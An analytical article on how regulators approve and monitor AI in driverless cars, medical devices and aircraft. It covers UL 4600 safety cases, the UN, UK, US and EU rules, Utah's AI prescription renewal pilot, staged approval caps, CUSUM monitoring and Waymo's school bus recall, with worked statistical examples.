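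UL 4600 is a standard for these cases. It first appeared in 2020 and covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*. Older car standards deal with hardware and software faults and with functions that perform inadequately. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes them as insufficient for AI that does all the driving, partly because such software behaves probabilistically.

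Under UL 4600, the safety case has to cover the vehicle and all the support that contributes to its safety. UL also requires a hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong and what the company has done about it. But UL says the standard does not set pass/fail criteria or an acceptable level of risk. According to GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the standard describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". A company that conforms to UL 4600 has made a reasonably complete argument, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

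### A safety case for one hazard

A hypothetical company wants to run driverless cars on freeways. One hazard in its hazard log is a car driving into a lane closed for roadworks and hitting a worker. The company makes three claims about this hazard.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The cars avoid 95% of closures, because the company gets the state's list and plans routes around them | Six months of route logs |
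| A car that meets a closure recognises it and stays out | 600 runs on a test track without a failure |
| A car that enters a closure anyway stops before reaching a worker nine times out of ten | 2,000 simulated entries |

Suppose a car would meet 50 closures per million miles if it took no notice of the list. By the rule of three, 600 runs without a failure put the failure rate below 1 in 200. The argument then multiplies the figures:

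Closures met: 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 per million miles

Closures entered: 2.5 ÷ 200 = 0.0125 per million miles

Workers hit: 0.0125 × 0.1 = 0.00125 per million miles, or one per 800 million miles

An assessor should start with the multiplication, because it assumes that the closures missing from the list are no harder than the ones on the track. They are probably harder, because a state's list is most likely to miss closures that crews set up at short notice, perhaps with fewer cones and an odd layout. If the cars fail at one in ten of the missing closures, they will hit a worker every 40 million miles, 20 times as often as the company calculated.

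The track evidence may also be weaker than it looks. If the 600 runs were 50 repetitions of each of 12 layouts, the company has tested only 12 layouts, and even if the system passed on all 12, it could still fail on more than one in five new layouts. The assessor would then ask which software version was used in the runs, and whether anyone had compared the simulated entries with real ones. The log may also omit some hazards entirely, such as a worker directing traffic by hand or a human driver following the robotaxi into the closure.

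The cars also share their software, so they tend to make the same mistake in the same place. In the incident that led to California's freeway ban, three Waymo cars entered a closure on U.S. Route 101. A safety case that treats failures as independent will underestimate how many cars can fail in one night.

The company can answer these objections by running more tests, changing the software, or narrowing the claim, for instance by not operating on freeways at night when crews are working. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* offers reusable patterns for safety arguments. These patterns help teams avoid forgetting a step, but a team can fill one in without thinking hard about the hazard.

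How rigorously an assessor challenges a safety case depends partly on who the assessor is. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but that person can work for the developer, according to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by one of the standard's principal contributors. The assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team judge its technical substance. In the example, an assessor could confirm that the 600 runs took place and that the claim refers to them, without asking whether 12 layouts were enough. A regulator that accepts a UL 4600 assessment therefore needs to challenge the technical substance itself or pay someone else to do it.

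### The UN rules on automated driving

The first worldwide rules for automated driving rely heavily on safety cases. A UN working party adopted the drafts in January 2026, and its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, voted for them on 24 June. The rules consist of two texts with a shared technical core. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, which recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation covers a wider group of countries, including the United States and China, and is a template that each may turn into national law.

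The binding version is not yet in force. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that it would take effect in about a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and the regulation becomes law six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

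A manufacturer will have to submit a safety case and show that its tests, including simulations, are credible. Auditors will examine its safety management system, which is how it finds and controls risks throughout the product's life. The vehicle must also record safety data, and the manufacturer must monitor performance after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March that the drafts depend more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

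The regulators also audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and someone has to decide which conditions count. In May, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Other experts replied that the draft already requires cars to handle animal behaviour, and asked whether the change would oblige cars to respond to insects. They postponed the question until July.

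An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but no one has set a crash rate for this benchmark. Under draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers can model a reference driver, compare behaviour, or combine the two, with no option presumed better. The manufacturer must explain its choice and select data on human drivers carefully.

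The choice of reference drivers can decide whether a system passes. In the IIHS study, the human rate was 4.06 crashes per million miles, and careful drivers would have had about 2.7. A system with a rate of 3.3 would have 19% fewer crashes than the average driver but 22% more than the careful one. It could still pass if the manufacturer's "careful" drivers were only a little better than average. The experts were still revising the guidance for a meeting in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A fixed reference population would be a useful addition.

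Under existing EU rules for fully automated vehicles, approval authorities or their technical services assess the system, as an amending regulation confirms. The rules as adopted in 2022 include an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which is about three times as strict as the American road death rate. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that it meets this limit. At 30 mph, that is 900 million miles, more than three times what Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. Manufacturers can therefore use the limit to guide a design but could not confirm by driving, before approval, that they meet it.

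### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a national authorisation to type approval. A vehicle passes the self-driving test if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The transport secretary must take a statement of safety principles into account when judging this. The government consulted on ten draft principles from June to September 2026. The government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

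Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) sets out the two aims the Act gives the principles. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use must make British roads safer than they would be without them. A fleet could achieve the first aim and fail the second. Suppose people drive 10 billion miles a year and have 10,000 injury crashes. Driverless cars that crash at two-thirds of that rate, the estimate for careful drivers, would have about 6,700 over the same distance. But if cheap rides and empty trips raised the distance to 16 billion miles, they would have about 10,700. The authorisation test covers only the vehicle, so it cannot establish whether its use will make the roads safer.

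The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that the Law Commissions considered three options for the standard when they reviewed the law: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and a driver safer than the average. Everyone they consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but people disagreed about how much safer. In a later consultation, 56% supported the "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it.

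The Act would also allow a higher standard. The department rejected one because nobody has defined or measured it, and because it would add to the UN requirements and delay cars that could prevent crashes. The last reason depends on the cars already being safer. As evidence, the department cites Waymo's results, but acknowledges that they come from one American operator and may not hold for other operators or in Britain.

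Members of the public in the department's workshops described careful driving by what drivers do, such as anticipating hazards, rather than by crash rates. The draft principles do the same, and British officials have adapted driving examiners' assessment for automated vehicles. RDW is considering a more concrete definition for automated lane keeping, in which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter training as a Dutch driving examiner.

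The department considers that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. This assumption is less reliable for software than for people, whose good habits in one situation tend to carry over to others. Software may handle every junction on a test route perfectly and then misread an unusual sign. The annual review of fleet performance that the Act requires could test the assumption, but only after approval.

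### The American plan for behaviour tests

NHTSA's planned rule on assessing automated driving (RIN 2127-AM99) is at the earliest stage. The agency first intends to ask the public how to assess these systems, a step listed for October 2026 in the official timetable. It then expects to identify "behavioral competencies", meaning things a car must be able to do, and objective, practicable and repeatable tests for them. It also plans to find measures that predict and track the safety results linked to each competency, which would address the weakest point of the British approach.

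Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He aims to finish the rulemaking before President Trump's term ends. In *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), Sidley doubts that he will, since even a proposed rule is far off. The agency told Congress that it was still researching how to test automated driving (NHTSA, 2026). It is also studying independent trip recorders, which could give regulators driving records that do not come from the manufacturer.

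American law steers NHTSA towards behaviour tests, because manufacturers certify their own cars and need a standard objective enough to check. A safety case does not fit easily into this system because someone has to judge it. The United States voted for the UN rules, but that did not make them American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) notes that a country can also decline to adopt the template if it explains why in writing.

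The main safety comparison in federal law applies to vehicles that don't meet an existing standard, for instance because they have no brake pedal. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) sets out four grounds for allowing their sale. Two require a level of safety at least equal to that of the standard or of ordinary vehicles. NHTSA must also publish a notice of the application, invite comments and publish its decision. A robotaxi that keeps its pedals and steering wheel can meet the existing standards and avoid this scrutiny, even if it runs the same software as one without them.

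These exemptions may become less necessary. Sidley counts eight planned rules that would adapt ten existing standards to driverless vehicles, but none would create a standard for how such a vehicle drives. In October 2026, the federal government described a path from limited to broader use of automated vehicles, including lorries (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*). Unless work on driving behaviour speeds up, wider use is likely to come before there are tests of that behaviour.

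### Medical devices, aircraft and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies across several sectors. According to the Royal Statistical Society's summary, it requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, document their work, provide for human oversight and achieve suitable performance before a system goes into service. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but providers do not have to show that the system improves on existing practice. The Act also requires testing against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand, which the vehicle rules mostly do not. These duties apply to many medical devices but largely not to cars and aircraft, because those have their own laws.

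The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the rules do not yet apply to AI in medical devices.

Most AI medical devices in the United States need only be substantially equivalent to an older device, so they are compared with another product rather than with a doctor or a patient's usual care. Small losses in performance can therefore add up unnoticed. If each new device could have a cancer detection rate two percentage points lower than the last and still count as equivalent, five generations could lower the rate from 90% to 80% without any device failing the test. High-risk devices instead require a reasonable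 assurance of safety and effectiveness.

Standards for conventional aircraft software require more rigorous development where a failure would do more harm. Regulators do not expect anyone to measure the software against their target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Engineers trace each part of the code to a requirement and check it. They cannot trace a trained network this way, because nobody writes the individual numbers that determine how it behaves.

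The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposes "learning assurance", which applies similar discipline to the data, training and testing. Its 2024 guidance covers AI that assists or works with a person, but not systems that act alone. The FAA's 2024 roadmap proposes starting with uses where a failure would do little harm, and distinguishes systems that engineers freeze before approval from those that keep learning in service. Neither agency has yet established a routine way to certify a learning system for a task where an error could destroy an aircraft.

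### The same questions for each set of rules

| Rules | What the developer must show | Who tests | Exposure data before approval | Analysis fixed in advance | Evidence public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation | No unreasonable risk, and safety equal to a competent and careful driver | The manufacturer; an authority reviews the safety case | No set distance | No; the manufacturer explains its method | No general duty |
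| British Act | Safe and legal driving; the draft standard is a careful and competent driver | Authorities, in a process not yet settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| US vehicle exemptions | Usually, safety equal to the standard or to ordinary vehicles | The manufacturer | No set distance | No | Notice and decision, but not confidential data |
| EU AI Act | Acceptable remaining risk | The provider, with an outside body for medical devices | No | Metrics and thresholds | Mostly not |
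| FDA | Equivalence to an older device, or reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | The manufacturer | No | In clinical trials | Summary of the decision |
| Aircraft certification | Failures rare enough for their consequences | The applicant, under supervision | No | The authority agrees the methods beforehand | Mostly not |

None of the six certification rules generally requires a developer to show that its system causes fewer harms per mile or per patient than the people it replaces. When a company advertises both its approval and a 40% reduction in injuries, the approval is usually not evidence of that reduction. California comes closer to requiring exposure data, but its 50,000 miles per stage are too few to compare injury rates.

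The rules address selection only in part. The UN guidance calls for care in choosing human drivers, and the AI Act requires data that represent the people and places where the system will work. None of the six rules includes a general requirement to correct for regression to the mean. This omission is minor before approval, since tests and safety cases seldom use before-and-after comparisons, but it becomes serious when a regulator has to judge whether an update has stopped a run of incidents.

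### Outcomes, behaviour or process

Regulators could judge a system by the harm it causes, by how it behaves in tests, or by how its developer works. People who favour judging by harm argue that the purpose of regulation is to reduce injuries. This standard also does not require the regulator to know what good driving looks like. Software that brakes early and waits too long at junctions may irritate the drivers behind it but hurt fewer people, and a regulator that insisted on human-like driving might reject it.

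A new system has no outcomes to judge, so a regulator that used only outcomes would have no basis for deciding whether to allow the first self-driving cars on the road.

Behaviour tests can supply that basis, and they also let a regulator act on a single event. Claims Journal reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Driving past a stopped school bus is wrong even when no child is crossing, so a regulator with a behaviour standard can act without waiting for a case where a child is crossing. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) also favours performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones because they leave engineers free to choose the design.

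Tests cover only situations that somebody thought of, and a developer can tune its software to the situations it knows will be tested. A driving test can expose an incompetent driver, human or not, but it includes too few situations to distinguish a good driver from an excellent one. An average driver in Waymo's cities covers about 265,000 miles between injury crashes and handles far more difficult situations over that distance than a programme of 1,000 test runs can include.

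Judging the process is most justified where harms are too rare to count and too varied to test. Aviation has little alternative, given Butler and Finelli's result. A company with a good process should also find hazards that no regulator has listed, and should know what to do when a car meets one. But a process review examines the product only indirectly. A company can keep an excellent hazard log and still misjudge the hazards, as in the roadworks example.

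The UN rules probably rely too much on process. Because they set no pass mark, two authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case, and under the binding regulation the others would normally have to accept the more lenient one's approval. A manufacturer could therefore apply to the authority it expects to be most lenient. A modest set of common behaviour tests, with some scenarios kept secret, would limit how lenient any authority could be. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the rules but regards them as the start of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

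### When a good average hides a harm

Even if a company could collect outcome data before approval, a large reduction in common harms could also hide a new one. If a software fault added a new kind of injury crash at a rate of 0.5 per million miles to Waymo's existing 0.67, the total would be 1.17, and the company could still report 69% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. Over 100 million miles, the fault would have caused 50 injury crashes.

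Robotaxis can cause harm without crashing. In July 2026, Morrison told companies to stop their cars from interfering with emergency services. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and the patient dies, the death would not appear in the car's injury rate because there was no collision. A hazard log can include this case, and a behaviour test can check for it.

An average can also hide people who are worse off. A system with 3.3 crashes per million miles, as in the example above, would improve on the average driver, but careful drivers would increase their risk by switching to it. This is a good argument for Britain's standard over one that requires only an improvement on the average.

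In medicine, the group that loses out may have no choice. Suppose software reads scans for 10,000 cancer patients, and 1,000 of them belong to a minority that was rare in the software's training data.

| Patients | Missed by doctors | Missed by software |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (9,000) | 450 (5%) | 270 (3%) |
| Minority (1,000) | 50 (5%) | 80 (8%) |
| All | 500 | 350 |

The software misses 30% fewer cancers than doctors overall, but 60% more in the minority. The 150 additional patients who get a correct diagnosis are an argument for using it anyway, but the hospital could instead use the software for the majority and keep doctors reading the minority's scans. That would reduce the total to 320 missed cancers and leave neither group worse off. The hospital can do this only if someone has measured the miss rates for the two groups separately.

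An ordinary validation study may not reveal the problem. A random sample of 1,000 cancers would include about 100 from the minority, with eight misses where the doctors' rate would predict five. Even at the doctors' rate, chance would produce eight or more misses about 13% of the time. Detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 480 cancers from the minority, so the study would need to recruit patients from that group deliberately. The Royal Statistical Society says firms often have little incentive to generate evidence that could reveal harm, and recommends giving regulators the power to require it.

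A regulator cannot demand such proof for every group. If it checked 20 groups at the 5% level, a system equally good for all of them would have about a 64% chance of appearing worse for at least one. The regulator would do better to choose, before the study, a few groups for which there is reason to expect trouble, such as patients who were rare in the training data or children getting off a school bus.

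## Limited approval, software updates and withdrawal

Some faults appear only after people start using a system, and some harms are too rare to measure before then. A regulator therefore has to decide how much use to allow while the evidence is still limited. Staged approval lets reliance grow in steps. Each stage has a cap on exposure, a level of human review, a fixed amount of evidence the developer must produce before the next stage, and a rule for returning to an earlier stage.

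### Setting the cap

Suppose an AI renews prescriptions, and call a renewal dangerous if it could seriously harm the patient. In the first stage, doctors check 300 renewals before the pharmacy receives them and find none that are dangerous. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. In the next stage, the AI acts first and doctors check afterwards. If the regulator will accept 10 dangerous renewals in that stage, the cap is

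10 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000 renewals

In general, if none of n renewals was dangerous and the regulator will accept H dangerous ones in the next stage, it should cap that stage at H × n ÷ 3 renewals.

| Renewals so far, none dangerous | Highest plausible rate | Cap for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,300 | 0.23% | 4,300 |
| 5,600 | 0.054% | 18,700 |

Even if the AI is as bad as the upper limit allows, patients would be expected to receive no more than about 10 dangerous renewals per stage. If one in 20 of these injures someone, the expected harm is half an injury per stage. Total use can still grow more than fourfold at each stage. A stricter regulator that accepted only three dangerous renewals per stage could still let total use double at each one.

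The rule for restoring advance review limits the harm further. Suppose the regulator considers a dangerous renewal rate of 0.1% acceptable and restores advance review if a fourth dangerous renewal occurs within 1,000 renewals. An AI with the acceptable rate would have about a 2% chance of triggering the rule by bad luck. An AI with a rate of 1% would almost certainly trigger it, after about 400 renewals on average, so patients would receive about four dangerous renewals instead of 10.

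These estimates assume that reviewers notice every dangerous renewal. If they notice only half, 300 clean checks provide only as much evidence as 150, and both the upper limit and the expected harm double.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has been trying something similar since January 2026. Doctronic, an AI health company, is allowed to renew residents' prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The patient pays $4, proves their identity and photographs the old prescription. The AI looks for a newer prescription in a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent tests. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

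The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed although it is titled a draft, requires doctors to review prescription renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review renewals after the pharmacy receives them. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

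Other accounts of these stages differ. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) applies the limits of 250 and 1,000 to each group of medicines. The agreement's drug list has nine groups, so the first stage could cover 2,250 requests instead of 250. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample. With only 100 reviews for 1,000 patients, finding no errors would put the upper limit on the error rate at 3% instead of 0.3%.

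The agreement lists measures for each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks and no rule for returning to an earlier stage. The state can end the agreement at any time, but it would first have to notice a problem. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and 1% were dangerous, a 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including any of the 10 dangerous renewals.

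### What Doctronic has reported

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare. Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information on the rest, which went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate.

The 97% figure is lenient because a second doctor could overrule an objection but not an approval. If second doctors had also reviewed the approvals and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have agreed with the AI in about 83% of cases.

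Utah's second pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medicines, does have pass marks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires doctors to agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Neither of Doctronic's figures would pass. But State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other. If so, a careful doctor might fail Legion's test too. A limit on dangerous renewals would be a better pass mark than a level of agreement.

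Agreement also cannot reveal missing information, because the reviewers judged each case from what the AI had gathered. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found no public sign that the AI can see laboratory results: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to patients' health records a condition of the pilot. The state's slides list stronger requirements on records and the removal of one drug among the pilot's improvements.

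By the end of September, Doctronic had received 2,317 requests, and the AI had completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety. Those 13 are 0.6% of all requests but more than 2% of those the AI completed, and it isn't clear which denominator is better.

Doctronic reports no adverse events, but the agreement requires it to report only those "of which Participant becomes aware". Even if none of 600 patients had been harmed, the true rate of harm could still be 1 in 200. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits either.

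### The dispute over the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the programme. The state refused to suspend the pilot. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, quotes the state's finding that the platform is "operating safely at the standard of care", which rested partly on doctors' oversight of the current stage. That oversight is a good defence of the first stage but not of the later ones, because in those the AI acts before a doctor reviews its work.

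The American College of Physicians objects to AI approving renewals independently, because a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a health law professor who sits on Utah's health AI advisory group, considers most of the drugs low risk but warns of "scope creep". Most drugs on the list fit her description, but the list originally included flecainide, one of the drugs that raised deaths in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. A cap for each group of drugs would prevent safe allergy renewals, however many, from being treated as evidence about heart drugs.

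In August, seven months after the launch, doctors were still reviewing every renewal in advance. So the results up to then come from an AI advising doctors, before patients had relied on it alone. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's figures for the state.

Utah is meanwhile adding new uses. In October, it allowed an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports further pilots, including one for physical therapy after childbirth. Starting each use with full review is consistent with staged approval. But the state has about 40 more proposals, and assessing them would take far more than ten volunteers.

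### Monitoring that triggers action

Once doctors stop checking every case, the rule for going back has to work from counts of harm as they arrive. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score for this purpose. After each block of use, the analyst adds the new harms and subtracts a fixed allowance, but never lets the score fall below zero:

New score = max(0, old score + harms − allowance)

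An alarm follows when the score reaches a chosen threshold. Because the score stops at zero, years of good results cannot hide a recent deterioration. The best allowance for detecting a rise from rate a to rate b is

(b − a) ÷ ln(b ÷ a)

Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The best allowance for detecting a doubling of that rate is 0.67 ÷ ln 2, or about 1 crash per million miles. After each block of a million miles, the number of crashes minus the allowance is added to the score, which can't fall below 0. If six successive blocks have 0, 2, 1, 3, 0 and 4 crashes, the score goes 0, 1, 1, 3, 2, 5. A threshold of 5 would set off an alarm after the sixth block.

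The table shows how the threshold affects false alarms and delay, assuming that crashes follow the Poisson distribution.

| Threshold | Average distance between false alarms | Average distance to detect a doubled rate | Extra injury crashes before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 million miles | 7 million miles | 5 |
| 5 | 297 million miles | 13 million miles | 9 |
| 8 | 3 billion miles | 21 million miles | 14 |

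At Waymo's pace in spring 2026, about 4 million miles a week, a threshold of 3 would produce a false alarm roughly every three months and detect a doubling in about two weeks. A threshold of 8 would produce one every 15 years but take more than five weeks to detect the same change. A fleet a tenth of the size would take ten times as long to detect it.

The right threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. An investigation imposes a small enough burden to justify a threshold of 3, while taking the whole fleet off the road might require 8. A regulator could use both, but it should choose them in advance, because an operator with thousands of customers will always be able to argue that the latest bad month was chance. Monthly reports like those RDW requires from Tesla can supply the data for such a chart, but not the thresholds for action.

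### Waymo and the school buses

Injury crash data would not have revealed one of Waymo's best-documented faults, which is that its cars illegally pass stopped school buses. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation in October, with no crashes or injuries on file. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reviewed footage from its own buses and by early December had found 20 illegal passes since August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*.

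Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated its software on 17 November and said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. Waymo refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. CBT News reports that NHTSA stepped up its inquiry after the Austin school district wrote to it about five more cases in November, although Waymo had said its software was already updated. The letter was dated 20 November, so most of the five cases may have happened before the 17 November update.

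In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. For software, a recall can simply mean an update, and the service continued.

A later incident gives clearer evidence that the problem persisted. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The software had sent the right query, so testing it alone would not have found this failure, and the tests also need to cover the remote staff.

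Five human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo's claim to do better than people may be true. Checking it requires knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, and how many they passed illegally.

A total suspension would probably have been excessive for a fleet with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo could instead have avoided streets with bus stops during loading times until it had tested the update. Showing that the cars fail in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters would take 3,000 encounters without a failure, many of which Waymo could stage on a test track. The district's cameras could then provide an independent check of the cars' behavior on the road. Reverting to older software would probably not have helped, since the passes began before the November update.

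### Which updates need a new review

Repeating the full review for every update would delay repairs like Waymo's, while allowing any update without review would make the original approval nearly meaningless. The FDA addresses this problem for medical devices with the predetermined change control plan. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The agency reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each one. Without a plan, significant changes generally need a new submission, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains.

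Suppose a company's software reads scans from three scanner models. Its plan might allow the company to retrain the software for two more scanner models if the new version finds at least 88% of 500 known cancers in scans the developers have never used. If the new version finds 86%, the company cannot release it. A new purpose, such as detecting a different disease, would normally fall outside the plan.

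The FDA sees the test in advance but does not have to approve each result, so the details of the test matter. If the company tries ten unsatisfactory versions and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one will pass is about 40%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts on the same scans. It should also compare each version with the one the FDA originally reviewed, so that small losses cannot build up over several updates.

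How much evidence a developer must renew depends on what the change could affect.

| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a scan reader | The list of known hazards | Accuracy on unused scans, including for the patients most at risk |
| Letting an AI approve cases it used to refer to doctors | Accuracy on the cases it already approved | Accuracy on the newly approved cases, with advance review |
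| Extending a robotaxi service to freeways | The record on surface streets | Tests and a human benchmark for freeways |
| Removing the person who checks | The accuracy of the software alone | The rate of uncaught errors, starting under a small cap |

The second change is a real possibility in Utah. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Those refusals were about 9% of all requests. They are the cases the AI classed as doubtful, so its record on easier cases is weak evidence of how well it would handle them. The agreement's stages count patients for the system as a whole, so 250 reviews could cover several versions of the software. Restarting the count after a change like this would be safer.

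### The cost of waiting

Caution can also lead to more deaths, as Kalra and David Groves argued in *The Enemy of Good* (RAND, 2017). They compared allowing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across many possible futures, early release nearly always saved more lives in the short term and always did in the long term, in some cases hundreds of thousands. They assumed that the cars really were safer at release and would keep improving.

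To see where the benefit comes from, suppose human drivers in a region cause 1,000 deaths a year. After release, driverless cars take over another 5% of driving each year. They start out 10% safer than people and, whether or not they are on the road, improve by 10 percentage points a year until they are 90% safer.

| What happens over ten years | Lives saved by early release | Lives saved by waiting for 90% |
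|---|---|---|
| The cars improve as expected | 1,875 | 135 |
| They stay 10% safer, so the waiting region never releases them | 275 | 0 |
| They are really 10% more dangerous and never improve | −275 | 0 |
| They improve, but a scandal after two years takes the early cars off the road for the decade | 25 | 135 |

Early release saves only five lives in the first year. Most of the benefit comes later, because half of all driving is automated by the tenth year, compared with 10% in the region that waited.

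Critics reply that improvement is not assured. Updates can make a system worse, and a regulator cannot confirm a 10% reduction in deaths before release. But in the example, the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. If the first and third rows were the only possibilities, early release would save more lives on average even with only a 15% chance of success. Uncertainty about improvement therefore justifies watching the cars closely, but is by itself a weak reason to keep them off the road.

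Even if driverless cars save lives overall, the objection about consent remains. Pedestrians never agreed to take part in the test, and some of the people killed by driverless cars would have lived if people had been driving. Human drivers also impose risks on strangers, and countries let learners practise on public roads even though learners are more dangerous than the average driver. But learners drive under restrictions, which is a reason to restrict new systems too.

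Patients in Utah choose to take part, but the terms make it harder for them to get redress. Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration, and that the state exempted the company from the usual duty to give patients their medical records. The state's slides list clearer terms on liability among the pilot's improvements. Access to records matters for safety as well as fairness, because patients without them will find it harder to show that a renewal caused harm, and the harm may never be counted.

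The last row of the table is the strongest case for waiting. After the 2023 crash in San Francisco, Cruise lost its permit, and General Motors later gave up on its robotaxis. But Waymo kept expanding, so the setback hurt Cruise much more than it hurt the technology. Cruise had also misled its regulator about the crash, and an honest account might have done less damage.

Staged approval is a compromise between those who want early release and those who would wait. A system can go into use before anyone has proved it safer, but its use stays small until there is more evidence. In the example, if a two-year trial delayed the cars' wider release by two years, the lives saved would fall from 1,875 to about 1,340, still ten times as many as waiting for 90% would save.

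In return, the trial would protect against a serious mistake. If it covered 1% of driving, human drivers would cause about 20 deaths over the same distance. A system twice as dangerous would cause about 40, which the regulator would almost certainly notice. A system 10% more dangerous would cause about 22. The regulator could not distinguish that from chance, so it would also need to watch injury crashes and specific faults.

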